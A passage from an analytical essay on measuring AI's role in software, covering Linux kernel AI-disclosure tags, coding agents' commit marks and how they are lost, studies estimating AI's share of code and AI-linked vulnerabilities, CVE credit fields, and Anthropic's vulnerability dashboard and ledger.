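| Record | Status | What a statistician could count |
|---|---|---|
| "Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3" | Proposed by Gilbert, 2025 | Patches that a tool largely wrote, by tool and version, including tools that aren't AI |
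| "Co-developed-by: Claude claude-opus-4-20250514" | Proposed by Levin, 2025 | Patches by AI model, after removing human co-authors |
| "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus" | Required from Linux 7.0 | AI-assisted patches, by product and model |
| "Assisted-by: LLM" | Replaced the named form in summer 2026 | AI-assisted patches |
| "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" | Suggested by Ryabitsev, July 2026 | AI-assisted patches, by task |
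| A note in the cover letter | Favoured from October 2026 | Nothing directly, until somebody reads and classifies the notes |

Without the model's name, researchers can't use the tags to track AI products' market shares in kernel work. In May 2026, according to daily.dev, the Linux news site Phoronix used the tags to identify fixes by GitHub Copilot and Claude Code in graphics drivers, Bluetooth and other areas. If the change had already taken effect, the tags would have listed both tools only as "LLM".

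A more serious loss is the chance to compare models. If a later study had found that one model's code often failed to release memory after an error, developers could have used the names to recheck every commit it had helped with, which was one of Gilbert's reasons for wanting a tag. Researchers could also have checked whether maintainers later had to repair fewer patches as models improved. Kernel developers don't decide when AI companies release new models, so a sudden change in patch quality after a release would have been better evidence of an effect than a comparison between people who use AI and people who don't.

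Even so, the numbers would have been small. Suppose that five models shared the 1,850 tagged commits in 7.3 equally, 370 each, and that maintainers later had to repair 5% of one model's commits and 8% of another's. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 370 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 370) ≈ 0.018

The observed gap of 0.03 is about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining two releases with the same figures would raise it to about 2.3, which is enough. The old format might therefore have produced a useful comparison within a few months.

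The names also had problems. Ts'o noted that some developers use unreleased products whose names are not public. He thought that the program around the model, such as Codex or Claude Code, was starting to matter too. Many people who objected to advertising a company would probably have accepted a list of the tasks done with AI. For most questions about AI's effects on software, researchers would learn more from the tasks than from the brand.

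AI review makes a yes-or-no tag even less useful. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a scheme that runs several leading models on each patch. If a model finds a bug and the contributor fixes it before the patch goes in, AI has helped with that commit too. If AI reviewed every patch, accurate tagging would soon put the tag on nearly every commit, and it would provide little information.

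### Tags that maintainers remove, and projects that forbid them

Corbet's maintainer who stripped the tags before applying patches adds a second step to the reporting rate. If contributors tag a fraction a of their AI-assisted patches and maintainers keep a fraction s of those tags, then

r = a·s

If a is 40% and s is 80%, 32% of AI-assisted commits carry the tag in the permanent history. Nobody can observe a directly, but a researcher can measure s by comparing the original emails in the public archive with the commits in the public history. The researcher needs to measure s separately for each subsystem, because a subsystem whose maintainer strips every tag would look free of AI no matter how many of its contributors disclosed their use.

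Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, turned this practice into a rule. It requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to list AI as a co-author or add "assisted-by" trailers, according to an LWN report that Laurent Pinchart quoted in the July debate. The policy is in the project's guide to pull requests, the proposals that contributors submit for review. If contributors follow it, a researcher who downloads only the Kubernetes code and its commits should find no AI trailers, even where contributors used AI.

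systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, asks for no disclosure. Its policy, which Brauner says he had the project adopt, treats AI like traditional text-processing tools. Contributors must do the thinking before they hand over the "grunt work", and must be able to explain the result. Those who can't may lose the maintainers' trust and eventually be barred from contributing. The policy protects the code by testing whether people understand it, much as STOC does with its videos, and it produces no data on AI use at all.

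Other projects have different rules. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, had essentially banned LLM-generated contributions by 2025, so contributors who use AI there have a strong reason to hide it. TNW reports that Debian, a Linux distribution, voted in August 2026 to permit AI-assisted work and make disclosure optional. Differences in disclosure rates between these projects would mostly reflect differences in their rules.

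### When review ends

At their next summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Levin, who had written the rule, posted the patch to remove it. He explained that many contributors did not know about the tag and others deliberately left it out, so maintainers couldn't rely on it to tell whether AI was involved. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, supported its removal. The patch was still pending on 16 October, but the instruction has since been removed from the documentation.

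Pinchart objected that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied that he would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and that developers should understand what they are doing. This didn't address Pinchart's objection, since the tag had never restricted anyone's tools. In the same week Torvalds posted a series of ten patches for which, he said, Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, while he ran the benchmarks himself. His account gives far more detail than an "LLM" tag would, but a program can't easily combine it with thousands of others.

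Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. An LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) describes a suggestion from the summit to put this information in the cover letter. This works as well as a tag for reviewers, and perhaps better, because there is room to explain. But the cover letter does not become part of the code's history when the maintainer applies the patch.

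LPAR, a personal blog, complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code introduced a serious defect. The worry is reasonable, but the tags covered only about a tenth of commits and often would not have settled the question. The blog also argues that hiding which parts are AI-generated could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where copyright registration requires identifying AI-generated material. That overstates the risk for a program with decades of human-written code, and the tags applied to whole commits, so they never showed which lines came from a model.

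By 1 November the merge window for version 7.4 had become the busiest on record, with 19,671 commits since 7.3. The headline of Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) gives AI as the cause. If the tag were still in use, a researcher could at least count the commits whose authors acknowledged AI help. Now they must search the mailing list for cover letters, read what each contributor wrote, and match every patch series to the resulting commits. Single patches often have no cover letter, and a series may have several versions with different notes.

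The archive does have one advantage over the history, since it includes patches that maintainers rejected. Ryabitsev opposed Gilbert's trailer in 2025 but would have accepted a standard, searchable line at the foot of the cover letter. This would keep AI products out of the permanent history and make it practical for researchers to count in the archive, although contributors could leave out the line as easily as they left out the tag.

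## Tags that coding tools write themselves

Kernel contributors had to remember the AI tag and choose to add it. Many coding agents (programs in which a language model edits files, runs tests and saves the result) mark each commit by default, so a count of these marks depends less on users' willingness to disclose than on whether they keep the default setting. Researchers have used the marks to estimate AI's share of public code and to trace security flaws to AI-written changes.

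### How the mark gets in, and how it gets lost

An agent usually saves its work with the same Git command a person would use, and often writes the commit message too. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the marks it may leave in the commit. Usually the developer remains the commit's author and the agent adds a trailer such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Less often, the agent is the author under its own bot account, as with Devin. Some tools add a phrase such as "Generated by", and Aider appends its name to the developer's name.

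Developers can easily turn the mark off. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* listed the co-author line as on by default, with a true-or-false option to remove it. A newer setting lets users replace the line with other text or leave it blank. Anthropic explains that a settings file in the user's home directory applies to every project on the machine, so a developer who disables the mark there once may leave no trace of the tool in any later commit. Crush, another coding agent, also adds a mark by default and has similar settings to turn it off.

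Tool makers also change the defaults. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that the default for adding Copilot as a co-author in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed in three consecutive releases. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), OpenAI's Codex left no sign in the commit history until early 2026, when it gained a setting to add one.

Marks can also disappear when a project accepts the work. Many GitHub projects "squash" all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, and the squashed commit has a new message. If an agent made three of a pull request's five commits, each with a trailer, whether the trailers survive depends on how the maintainer or GitHub writes that message.

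As with the kernel's tags, the reporting rate is a product of shares, but automatic marks have three:

r = m·k·s

m is the share of AI-assisted commits made with tools that add a mark, k is the share of those where the user keeps the mark, and s is again the share of marks that survive merging. If m is 60%, k is 80% and s is 70%, about 34% of AI-assisted commits carry a mark. If another popular tool then starts adding marks and m rises to 80%, that share rises to about 45%. The number of marked commits would grow by a third even if AI use stayed the same.

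### Forged and mistaken marks

Anyone can type a co-author line by hand. Git also lets the person making a commit enter any author name and date without checking either. The Record's 2026 article *GitHub dismissed security reports on flaws now exploited by supply-chain worm* described how variants of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that steals credentials and infects software packages, made malicious commits under the names of trusted engineers and backdated them to look like routine edits from years earlier. GitHub displayed the forged author's name and photo as if it had confirmed them.

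Deep Specter Research, a security firm, reported both problems to GitHub, which closed the reports as ineligible. GitHub replied that users supply author names and dates by design, and that developers can sign their commits cryptographically. The engineers the attackers impersonated had not turned on those protections.

GitHub records which account pushed (uploaded) each commit, and the pusher cannot forge that record. But the record does not appear on the commit's page and is public for only about 90 days. A researcher who saved these records in time could check whether a commit under a bot's name came from the bot's account. The records would be less useful for Claude Code on a developer's own computer, because the agent normally pushes with the developer's credentials. They would then show the developer's account whether or not AI wrote the code.

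Few people have an obvious reason to forge an AI mark, and mistakes have probably caused more trouble than forgery. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the commits cited in GitHub's security advisories for AI marks and found them in 498 advisories. They discarded 29 of these because the co-author was a person named Devin, and nearly all of the 29 involved the same contributor.

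### AI's share of public commits

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) made the broadest count in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for bot accounts, message signatures, author names with a tool's suffix, and configuration files that agents leave in a project. They found 315,426 projects with at least one AI-marked commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Excluding conventional bots, AI-marked commits grew from 1.6% of activity in those projects in December to 6.7% in March.

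The 6.7% can't be read as AI's share of all public code, because the denominator omits projects with no marked commits. The growth is more informative, since adding those projects would lower both percentages without changing their ratio much, provided that total activity in the included and omitted projects changed at similar rates. The marked share therefore roughly quadrupled in three months, though some of the increase may come from more tools marking their commits.

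Searching for bot accounts alone would have missed most of this activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) had Claude's account as the author. The wider search also picked up some false matches. In samples the researchers checked by hand, every bot-account match was correct, while 75% of message-signature matches were correct in the earlier snapshot and 90.5% in the later one.

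The tools also put their tags in different places, so a comparison between tools can reverse depending on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Tool | Marked commits, to late 2025 | Agent pull requests in AIDev |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot agent | 1,127,201 | 50,447 |
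| Claude Code | 850,157 | 5,137 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 29,744 |
| OpenAI Codex | 843 | 814,522 |
| Cursor | 0 | 32,941 |

Codex has by far the most pull requests of any agent but is almost absent from the commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merging, and the lack of any Codex signature in that period must also have contributed. Counting commits instead of pull requests also changes what kind of work agents seem to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

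Horikawa and colleagues studied a smaller set of established projects, which makes the denominator clearer. Their 1,226 repositories were all created before April 2020, had at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and had received at least one pull request from an agent. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of the commits carried a mark from Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the marked commits. The count excludes Codex because the researchers' rules could not identify its commits.

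The share of lines is a little lower, at 5.5%, even though AI commits are typically larger. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that the median AI-assisted commit was three times the size of a human one. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human one 21. But a few enormous human commits, of the kind that add or delete whole libraries, make up much of the total number of lines.

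In these studies, "human" only means that a commit has no recognised mark. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no mark, so a study based on marks would have counted them as human work.

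### Estimating AI code without marks

Another approach is to examine the code itself. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI, then applied it to Python code on GitHub. For human examples they used functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. For AI examples they had one model describe a human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Because the two functions in each pair do the same job, the classifier could learn differences in style instead of task.

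They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States. That is five times the share of marked commits that Horikawa and colleagues found in 2025 and 2026, although agents had spread widely by then.

Much of the difference must come from AI use that leaves no mark. In 2024 most developers who used AI accepted autocomplete suggestions or pasted code from a chatbot, then committed the result under their own names. Khosravani and Mockus searched their December 2024 snapshot for traces of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent and found none, as expected, because those agents came out later. So the classifier's 30% covers a period when counting automatic marks would have found almost no AI use.

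The two figures also measure different things. A marked commit may contain ten functions or none, Python is only one language, and American developers may use AI more than others, so dividing 6% by 30% would not give the reporting rate.

The classifier can also be wrong. If people's own style has changed since 2018, perhaps because they read so much AI code, some human functions will resemble AI ones. Horikawa and colleagues found that human commits did change between 2020 and 2026, with longer messages and more lines changed per file. Their detector scored higher when the human commits in its training data came from before coding agents than when they came from the same period as the AI commits, partly because it was detecting the date.

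They also removed every signature and tested how well detectors could find the agents' commits. The best detector had a precision of 0.332, so only a third of the commits it flagged had originally carried a signature. Most of its success came from the length of the commit message, since Claude Code's messages were about seven times as long as people's. Its real precision may be higher, because some of the "human" commits it flagged were probably AI work without a signature. But nobody can say how many, so a detector like this cannot replace the missing signatures.

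### From a published flaw back to an AI mark

AI marks have one use that comes closer to measuring an effect. Researchers can start from a security flaw and ask whether AI wrote the faulty code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, named after "vibe coding" (letting AI write software with little human review), has done this for flaws published since May 2025. The method has five steps, which Vibe Security Radar sets out on its methodology page:

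1. Collect published security advisories from public databases.
2. Find the commit that fixed each flaw, using links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
3. Trace the code involved in the fix back to the commits that last changed it, with a Git command called "blame".
4. Check those earlier commits for marks from any of 40 AI tools.
5. Have a language model study the fix, then judge whether the marked commit really introduced the flaw.

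To deal with squash merges, Georgia Tech SSLab retrieves the original commits from GitHub, which recovers some marks that the final history has lost.

As of 24 March 2026, the Radar had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code and rated 43 of them high or critical. It had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% had a fix that the program could trace. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those roughly 11,200 advisories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

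The third step is the most error-prone. If a flaw consists of a missing check, the fix may only add lines, so there is no old line to trace. If someone has since reformatted the file, the trace may stop at the reformatting. *MAS-SZZ* (2026), a method in which several AI agents trace a flaw's origin, beat the best conventional tracing algorithm by up to 65% on F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses. A gain that large implies that conventional tracing often picks the wrong commit. The Radar's language-model check should remove many false links, but it cannot recover the commit that introduced a flaw if the trace never reached it.

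The Radar also misses unmarked AI code. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the 74 cases confirmed at the time were a lower bound, and that the other cases did not necessarily involve human-written code. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent project that appears to be heavily vibe-coded. It had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI had been stripped out. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimated that the real number of cases was five to ten times higher.

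That would be 390 to 780 cases instead of 78. The multiplier is plausible for projects that remove their marks but may be too high for those that keep them. The Radar has no independent way to check it.

Rankings of tools are unreliable for the same reason. The Radar will include many cases from a tool that signs every commit and none from a tool that signs nothing, so a company could improve its tool's record by making the signature optional or turning it off.

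The Radar's largest gap is that it doesn't measure how much AI code there is, which a researcher would need to know to say whether AI code is more dangerous. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* says the project was meant to track flaws that nobody else was tracking, and it does that. Its monthly cases rose almost sixfold between January and March 2026, but the share of commits marked as AI-assisted and the number of advisories were also rising fast. GitHub published at least 1,366 reviewed advisories in March 2026, according to Segal and colleagues, compared with no more than 422 in any month of 2025. More AI code and more searching for flaws could explain the whole increase without any change in the code's quality.

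Dividing by AI's share of commits would not settle the matter either. In March, 6.7% of commits in adopting projects carried AI marks, and the Radar linked 0.7% of traceable flaws to AI. These figures don't show that AI code is ten times safer, because many of the flaws published that month must have been in code written years earlier, before agents existed, and the newest AI code had hardly been examined. A fair comparison would take marked and unmarked commits of similar size and purpose from the same project and month, and follow both for the same length of time.

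Khosravani and Mockus tried a rough version of this for ordinary bugs. When a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. Claude Code's commits were also undone less often than people's (1.1% against 1.6%). This is weak evidence against the idea that AI commits cause more bugs. Khosravani and Mockus warn that the archive lacks many recent commits, so the previous commit they could see was often not the real one.

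Segal and colleagues found evidence of AI use in 469 security advisories, mostly on the commits that fixed the flaw. These made up 0.05% of all reviewed advisories in 2024, 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, with monthly shares of 6.4% to 9.9% from July to September. The denominator is known because GitHub's database lists every advisory.

They then compared how long GitHub took to review each advisory after publication. Advisories with AI evidence took 22 days on average, while other advisories published in the same months took 19. The difference of about two and a half days could be chance. Advisories from mid-2022 to August 2025 took 35 days on average, but most of the apparent 13-day saving came from changes in how advisories reached GitHub, which affected advisories with and without AI evidence. The AI marks were the same in both comparisons, so the results differed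 because of the choice of comparison group.

### Objections to default marks

Many developers dislike these tags because they look like advertising. Maher, in *How to Disable Claude Code Attribution*, writes "No more AI advertising in your git history". He has a point, since the default puts a company's name into a permanent public record, free of charge, every time someone uses its product. Brauner made the same complaint about naming models in the kernel. A neutral phrase would meet the objection, and Claude Code already lets users write their own. But the programs that count AI commits search for known names, so they would miss a custom phrase unless many projects agreed on one.

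Others object to the clutter. *Remove Co-Authored-By from Claude Code Commits* adds that the line can trigger automated attribution checks, but it also advises developers to read a project's guidelines first, because some projects require AI attribution.

Trailers also reduce privacy, because they publicly reveal which tool a developer uses and perhaps which supplier an employer has chosen. Claude Code also adds a link to the session when someone commits from its cloud service. Developers can remove the link and keep the co-author line, which seems a reasonable compromise.

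Licensing worries are more serious. A co-author line looks like a claim of authorship, which a model can't hold, and it may draw attention in a project that bans AI code. But deleting the line does not change how the code was made, so if AI-written code causes a legal problem, the project will still have that problem and the affected code will be much harder to find.

*Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) argues that the default gives Claude Code too little credit. It recommends listing Claude Code as the author of commits where it wrote both the changes and the message, and keeping the developer's own commits separate. This would be much better for statistics than one trailer covering everything from a suggested line to a finished program. An update to the post recommends the resulting audit trail as preparation for the EU AI Act, although the Act's duty to mark AI output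 does not cover source code.

Khosravani and Mockus want a standard AI field in Git commits, modelled on the Signed-off-by trailer. Horikawa and colleagues ask the makers of coding agents to record attribution at commit time. A common format would make the tools comparable and AI-assisted commits easier to count. It would still miss code that a developer copies from a chatbot, because no AI tool takes part in that commit.

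## Crediting AI in security advisories

The marks that coding agents leave can show who wrote code, but not who found a security flaw in it. Credit for finding a flaw, if anyone records it, appears in the public notice about the flaw, called a security advisory, or in a vulnerability database. AI models have found many flaws in 2026, so these records could be a good source on one of AI's more visible effects. But their credits for finders are patchy, and the main US database omits them.

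### From finder to database

The process usually starts when the finder, perhaps an outside researcher or a customer, privately reports a flaw to the supplier, the company or open-source project that makes the software. The supplier checks the report and prepares a fix. In the meantime, both sides normally keep the flaw secret under an embargo, so that attackers don't learn of it before users can protect themselves.

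The flaw then needs an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the international naming system for such flaws. Hundreds of numbering authorities (CNAs), including software companies, open-source projects and security researchers, assign the identifiers and publish the records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first chance to assign an identifier to the authority whose remit best covers the flaw, often the supplier itself. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, the programme finds another authority to assign it.

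The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies published CVE records and adds details such as severity scores. Many security tools take their data from the NVD rather than directly from the CVE catalogue.

Some flaws never reach the catalogue. A finder may not report a flaw, and a supplier may reject the report or fix the flaw without asking for an identifier. A flaw discovered by an AI model is therefore catalogued only after several people have acted on it.

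### Three ways AI can be involved

AI can be involved in a vulnerability by finding the flaw, writing the record, or writing the faulty code. A researcher may use a model to find a mistake that a person made 20 years ago, then write the report by hand. A supplier may find a flaw through ordinary testing and have a chatbot draft the description. Researchers can sometimes tell from commit marks that a coding agent wrote the faulty code. A single "AI involved" box would count flaws that AI helped to remove together with flaws that AI helped to create.

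According to the CVE Program's description of the CVE format, a record must include the affected product and versions, the type of problem, a description and a reference, but credits are optional. Each credit is free text, to which the numbering authority may add a type such as "finder", "reporter" (who notifies the supplier), "remediation developer" (who prepares the fix) or "tool" (for the names of tools used to find the flaw).

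The "tool" type can name an AI model or an older program such as CodeQL, which searches code by fixed rules, so an analyst has to work out which tools are AI. Names are entered as free text, which makes this harder. *Vulnerability Credits*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, lists 27,816 credited names, with "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)" as separate contributors credited on one advisory each. The field also cannot record that a finder used no AI.

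GitHub publishes security advisories and is a CVE numbering authority. GitHub's *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* explains that it copied its credit types from CVE. When someone who submitted a private report is credited, GitHub automatically labels them the "reporter". A researcher who used a model to find the flaw is therefore listed as the reporter, and the model is not listed unless somebody adds it.

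GCVE, a separate and more decentralised numbering scheme, has a field for AI's part in writing the record. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), published in its current version on 14 June, defines four levels:

| Value of ai_level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| none | Nobody used AI or automated processing |
| assisted | AI or automation helped, but a human analyst remained the main author or decision-maker |
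| augmented | AI or automation materially enriched, transformed, classified or summarised the information |
| generated | AI produced the content with little or no human-written input |

Unless the level is "none", the publisher should add a review status (none, partial or full) and, if known, the model. The annotation can cover the whole record or one field, such as the description.

This annotation is better for statistics than most journal rules on AI disclosure because it has an explicit "none" and separates how much the AI did from whether a person checked the result. But it is optional, and its levels cover other automated processing as well as AI. It also describes how the record was written, not how the flaw was found. If a model found a flaw and a person then wrote the record unaided, the correct annotation would be "none", so a count of these annotations would be a poor measure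 of how many flaws AI finds.

CVE numbering authorities could add something similar without waiting for a new version of the format, because the current one allows extra fields whose names begin with "x_". GCVE's annotation is already in such a field.

### Who fills in the credits

Anas Mohiuddin Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 2,294 of them (46.9%). That figure averages authorities that nearly always give credits with authorities that never do.

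| Numbering authority | Records | With credits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 | 0% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 | 92% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 | 0% |
| Linux | 416 | 0 | 0% |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 | 100% |
| VulDB | 291 | 290 | Over 99% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 | 57% |
| Apache | 96 | 60 | 63% |
| MITRE | 86 | 0 | 0% |
| All authorities, including others | 4,889 | 2,294 | 46.9% |

GitHub, Microsoft, Linux and MITRE published 1,510 of the records, 31% of the total. The credits field would not show AI's role in finding any of those flaws, no matter how many it found. The mix of publishers also affects the overall credited share, as with Elsevier's share of engineering articles. If GitHub had published twice as many records in those two weeks, the credited share would have fallen from 46.9% to 42.0%.

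GitHub does collect credit information. Syed found 238 GitHub CVE records whose linked GitHub advisories publicly credited somebody. All 238 records included severity scores and problem types, but none included credits. The files that GitHub exports in OSV, another standard format, also lacked credits. When a user reported the omission in January 2023, GitHub replied that including credits would have made the project two to three times as much work, and that it would return to them later. The issue was still open in August 2026.

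Credits that reach the CVE catalogue do not carry over to the NVD. Syed looked up 43 credited CVE records in the NVD and found all 43, but none had credits. The sample is small, but the result should hold for every record because the NVD's data format has no credits field. Researchers who use the NVD will therefore find no credits for AI or anyone else.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps run the Linux kernel's numbering authority, replied to Syed's post on the security mailing list. He wrote that almost every field is optional and that most authorities leave this one empty. One reason he gave was "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when anyone tries to fill it in. Syed accepted the point and added that if the field stays empty because people can't agree on who found a bug, that is an argument against making it mandatory.

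Syed probably conceded too much. Squabbling over credit can't explain the 238 GitHub records, because GitHub had already published a credit for each of those flaws after the person named accepted it. Squabbling over credit is a better argument against a mandatory list of finders than against a mandatory question about method, since two researchers who both claim a bug may each be willing to say whether they used a model.

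A question about method would also have problems, because a numbering authority often knows only what the finder chose to tell it. Finders, like journal authors, may not disclose their use of AI because they fear it will count against them. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants complained of duplicate findings, false alarms and polished reports of flaws that did not exist. Some described growing distrust of AI-generated reports.

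### Counting one company's findings

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic claimed the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

A week later VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, tried to find them in the CVE catalogue. It searched every record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75. Of these, 35 described flaws in Claude Code, other Anthropic tools or connected products, rather than flaws AI had found. The other 40 described flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers or their partners, with 28 in the Firefox browser, nine in the encryption library wolfSSL, and one each in NGINX, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. VulnCheck could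 tie only one of the 40, the FreeBSD flaw, explicitly to Glasswing.

The wording of the credits varied. The Firefox records named seven people "using Claude from Anthropic", while the credits for one wolfSSL flaw and for the OpenSSL flaw named an Anthropic employee without mentioning a model. Counting only credits that named Claude would have given a total of 38 flaws. Searching for "Anthropic" misses outside researchers who used Claude but did not mention the company. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a serious flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ software, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". VulnCheck's search would have missed his credit unless it included Anthropic's name.

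The Glasswing count was low partly because 30 of the 40 records predated the announcement, and partly because there was no standard way to name a programme in a credit. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. By November the dashboard listed 11 of the 40 records, nine for wolfSSL and one each for NGINX and FreeBSD.

The dashboard covers what Anthropic found and reported with several models, but not what partners such as Microsoft found in their own products, so it does not give Glasswing's total output. The name "Glasswing" may also soon stop being useful. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic merged Glasswing and another access programme into three tiers in October 2026.

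### Why the dashboard and the catalogue differ

Anthropic's figures are far larger than the number of credits, and they get smaller at each stage. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
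| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories or identifiers | 88 | 733 |
| CVE records | 27 | 230 |

The 733 identifiers consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. They cover fewer than 733 flaws, because one flaw can have both kinds, and a few flaws on the dashboard have two CVE records.

Most of the difference between 37,966 candidates and 230 CVE records is backlog. Six security firms check candidates for Anthropic by reproducing each flaw and writing a report, and Anthropic says this human review is the slowest step. The number of candidates that had not reached a maintainer rose from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November, so the models were finding them faster than people could pass them on. Once maintainers receive a report, they also need time to write a fix.

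Embargoes keep much of the remaining information from the public. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a policy of publishing after 90 days or after a patch, with a further 45-day wait for full technical details and extensions for suppliers who are making progress. In November the dashboard identified fewer than half of the 230 CVE records. The others covered flaws still under embargo, or the assigning authority had not yet published them.

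Anthropic keeps a public ledger that lets outsiders count security flaws before their details are published. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the ledger lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. A disclosure rule for AI-found flaws could use the same method to get a total without helping attackers, provided that companies had to enter every finding promptly.

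Missing credits account for the rest. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some ship a fix without one. Where a CVE record exists, the credit depends on the numbering authority. Two of the CVE records on the dashboard are for flaws in the Linux kernel, whose authority gave no credits in the 416 records Syed examined. Searching the CVE credits for Anthropic would almost certainly miss both.

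The growth figures are also misleading. Anthropic's CVE records increased more than eightfold between May and November, while the number of candidate flaws rose by about two-thirds. A researcher who saw only the CVE records would conclude that AI had become far better at finding flaws, but much of the increase came from people working through the queue.

### How far to trust the company's own count

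Like OpenAI's account of its mathematical results, the dashboard is a company's report on its own product, but Anthropic does give outsiders something to check. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, noted that the ledger linked only 14 of its published flaws to a CVE record, although all of them had one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes a later check, which found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. One Anthropic list had 70 CVE records and another had 82. Embargoes might explain part of the gap in patched flaws, but the mismatch between the two lists looks like poor record-keeping.

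Deciding what counts as a vulnerability is harder. By November the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will not fix because they pose no practical danger. Help Net Security reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, so the rate may not apply to the rest. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this independent check. Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes a new scanner that could add many more by sending unreviewed reports to projects that sign up for them.

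Maintainers often judge flaws more strictly than AI does. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from Mythos, and his team accepted one. Garrity found that, among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A count of "serious flaws found by AI" could therefore fall by nearly half if it used maintainers' ratings instead of Claude's.

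The ledger also contains some evidence of what would have happened without AI, which credits almost never provide. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so Claude's discoveries did not affect those fixes. As the backlog ages, other researchers will probably find more of these flaws first, some of them with AI tools.

### What credited discoveries can support

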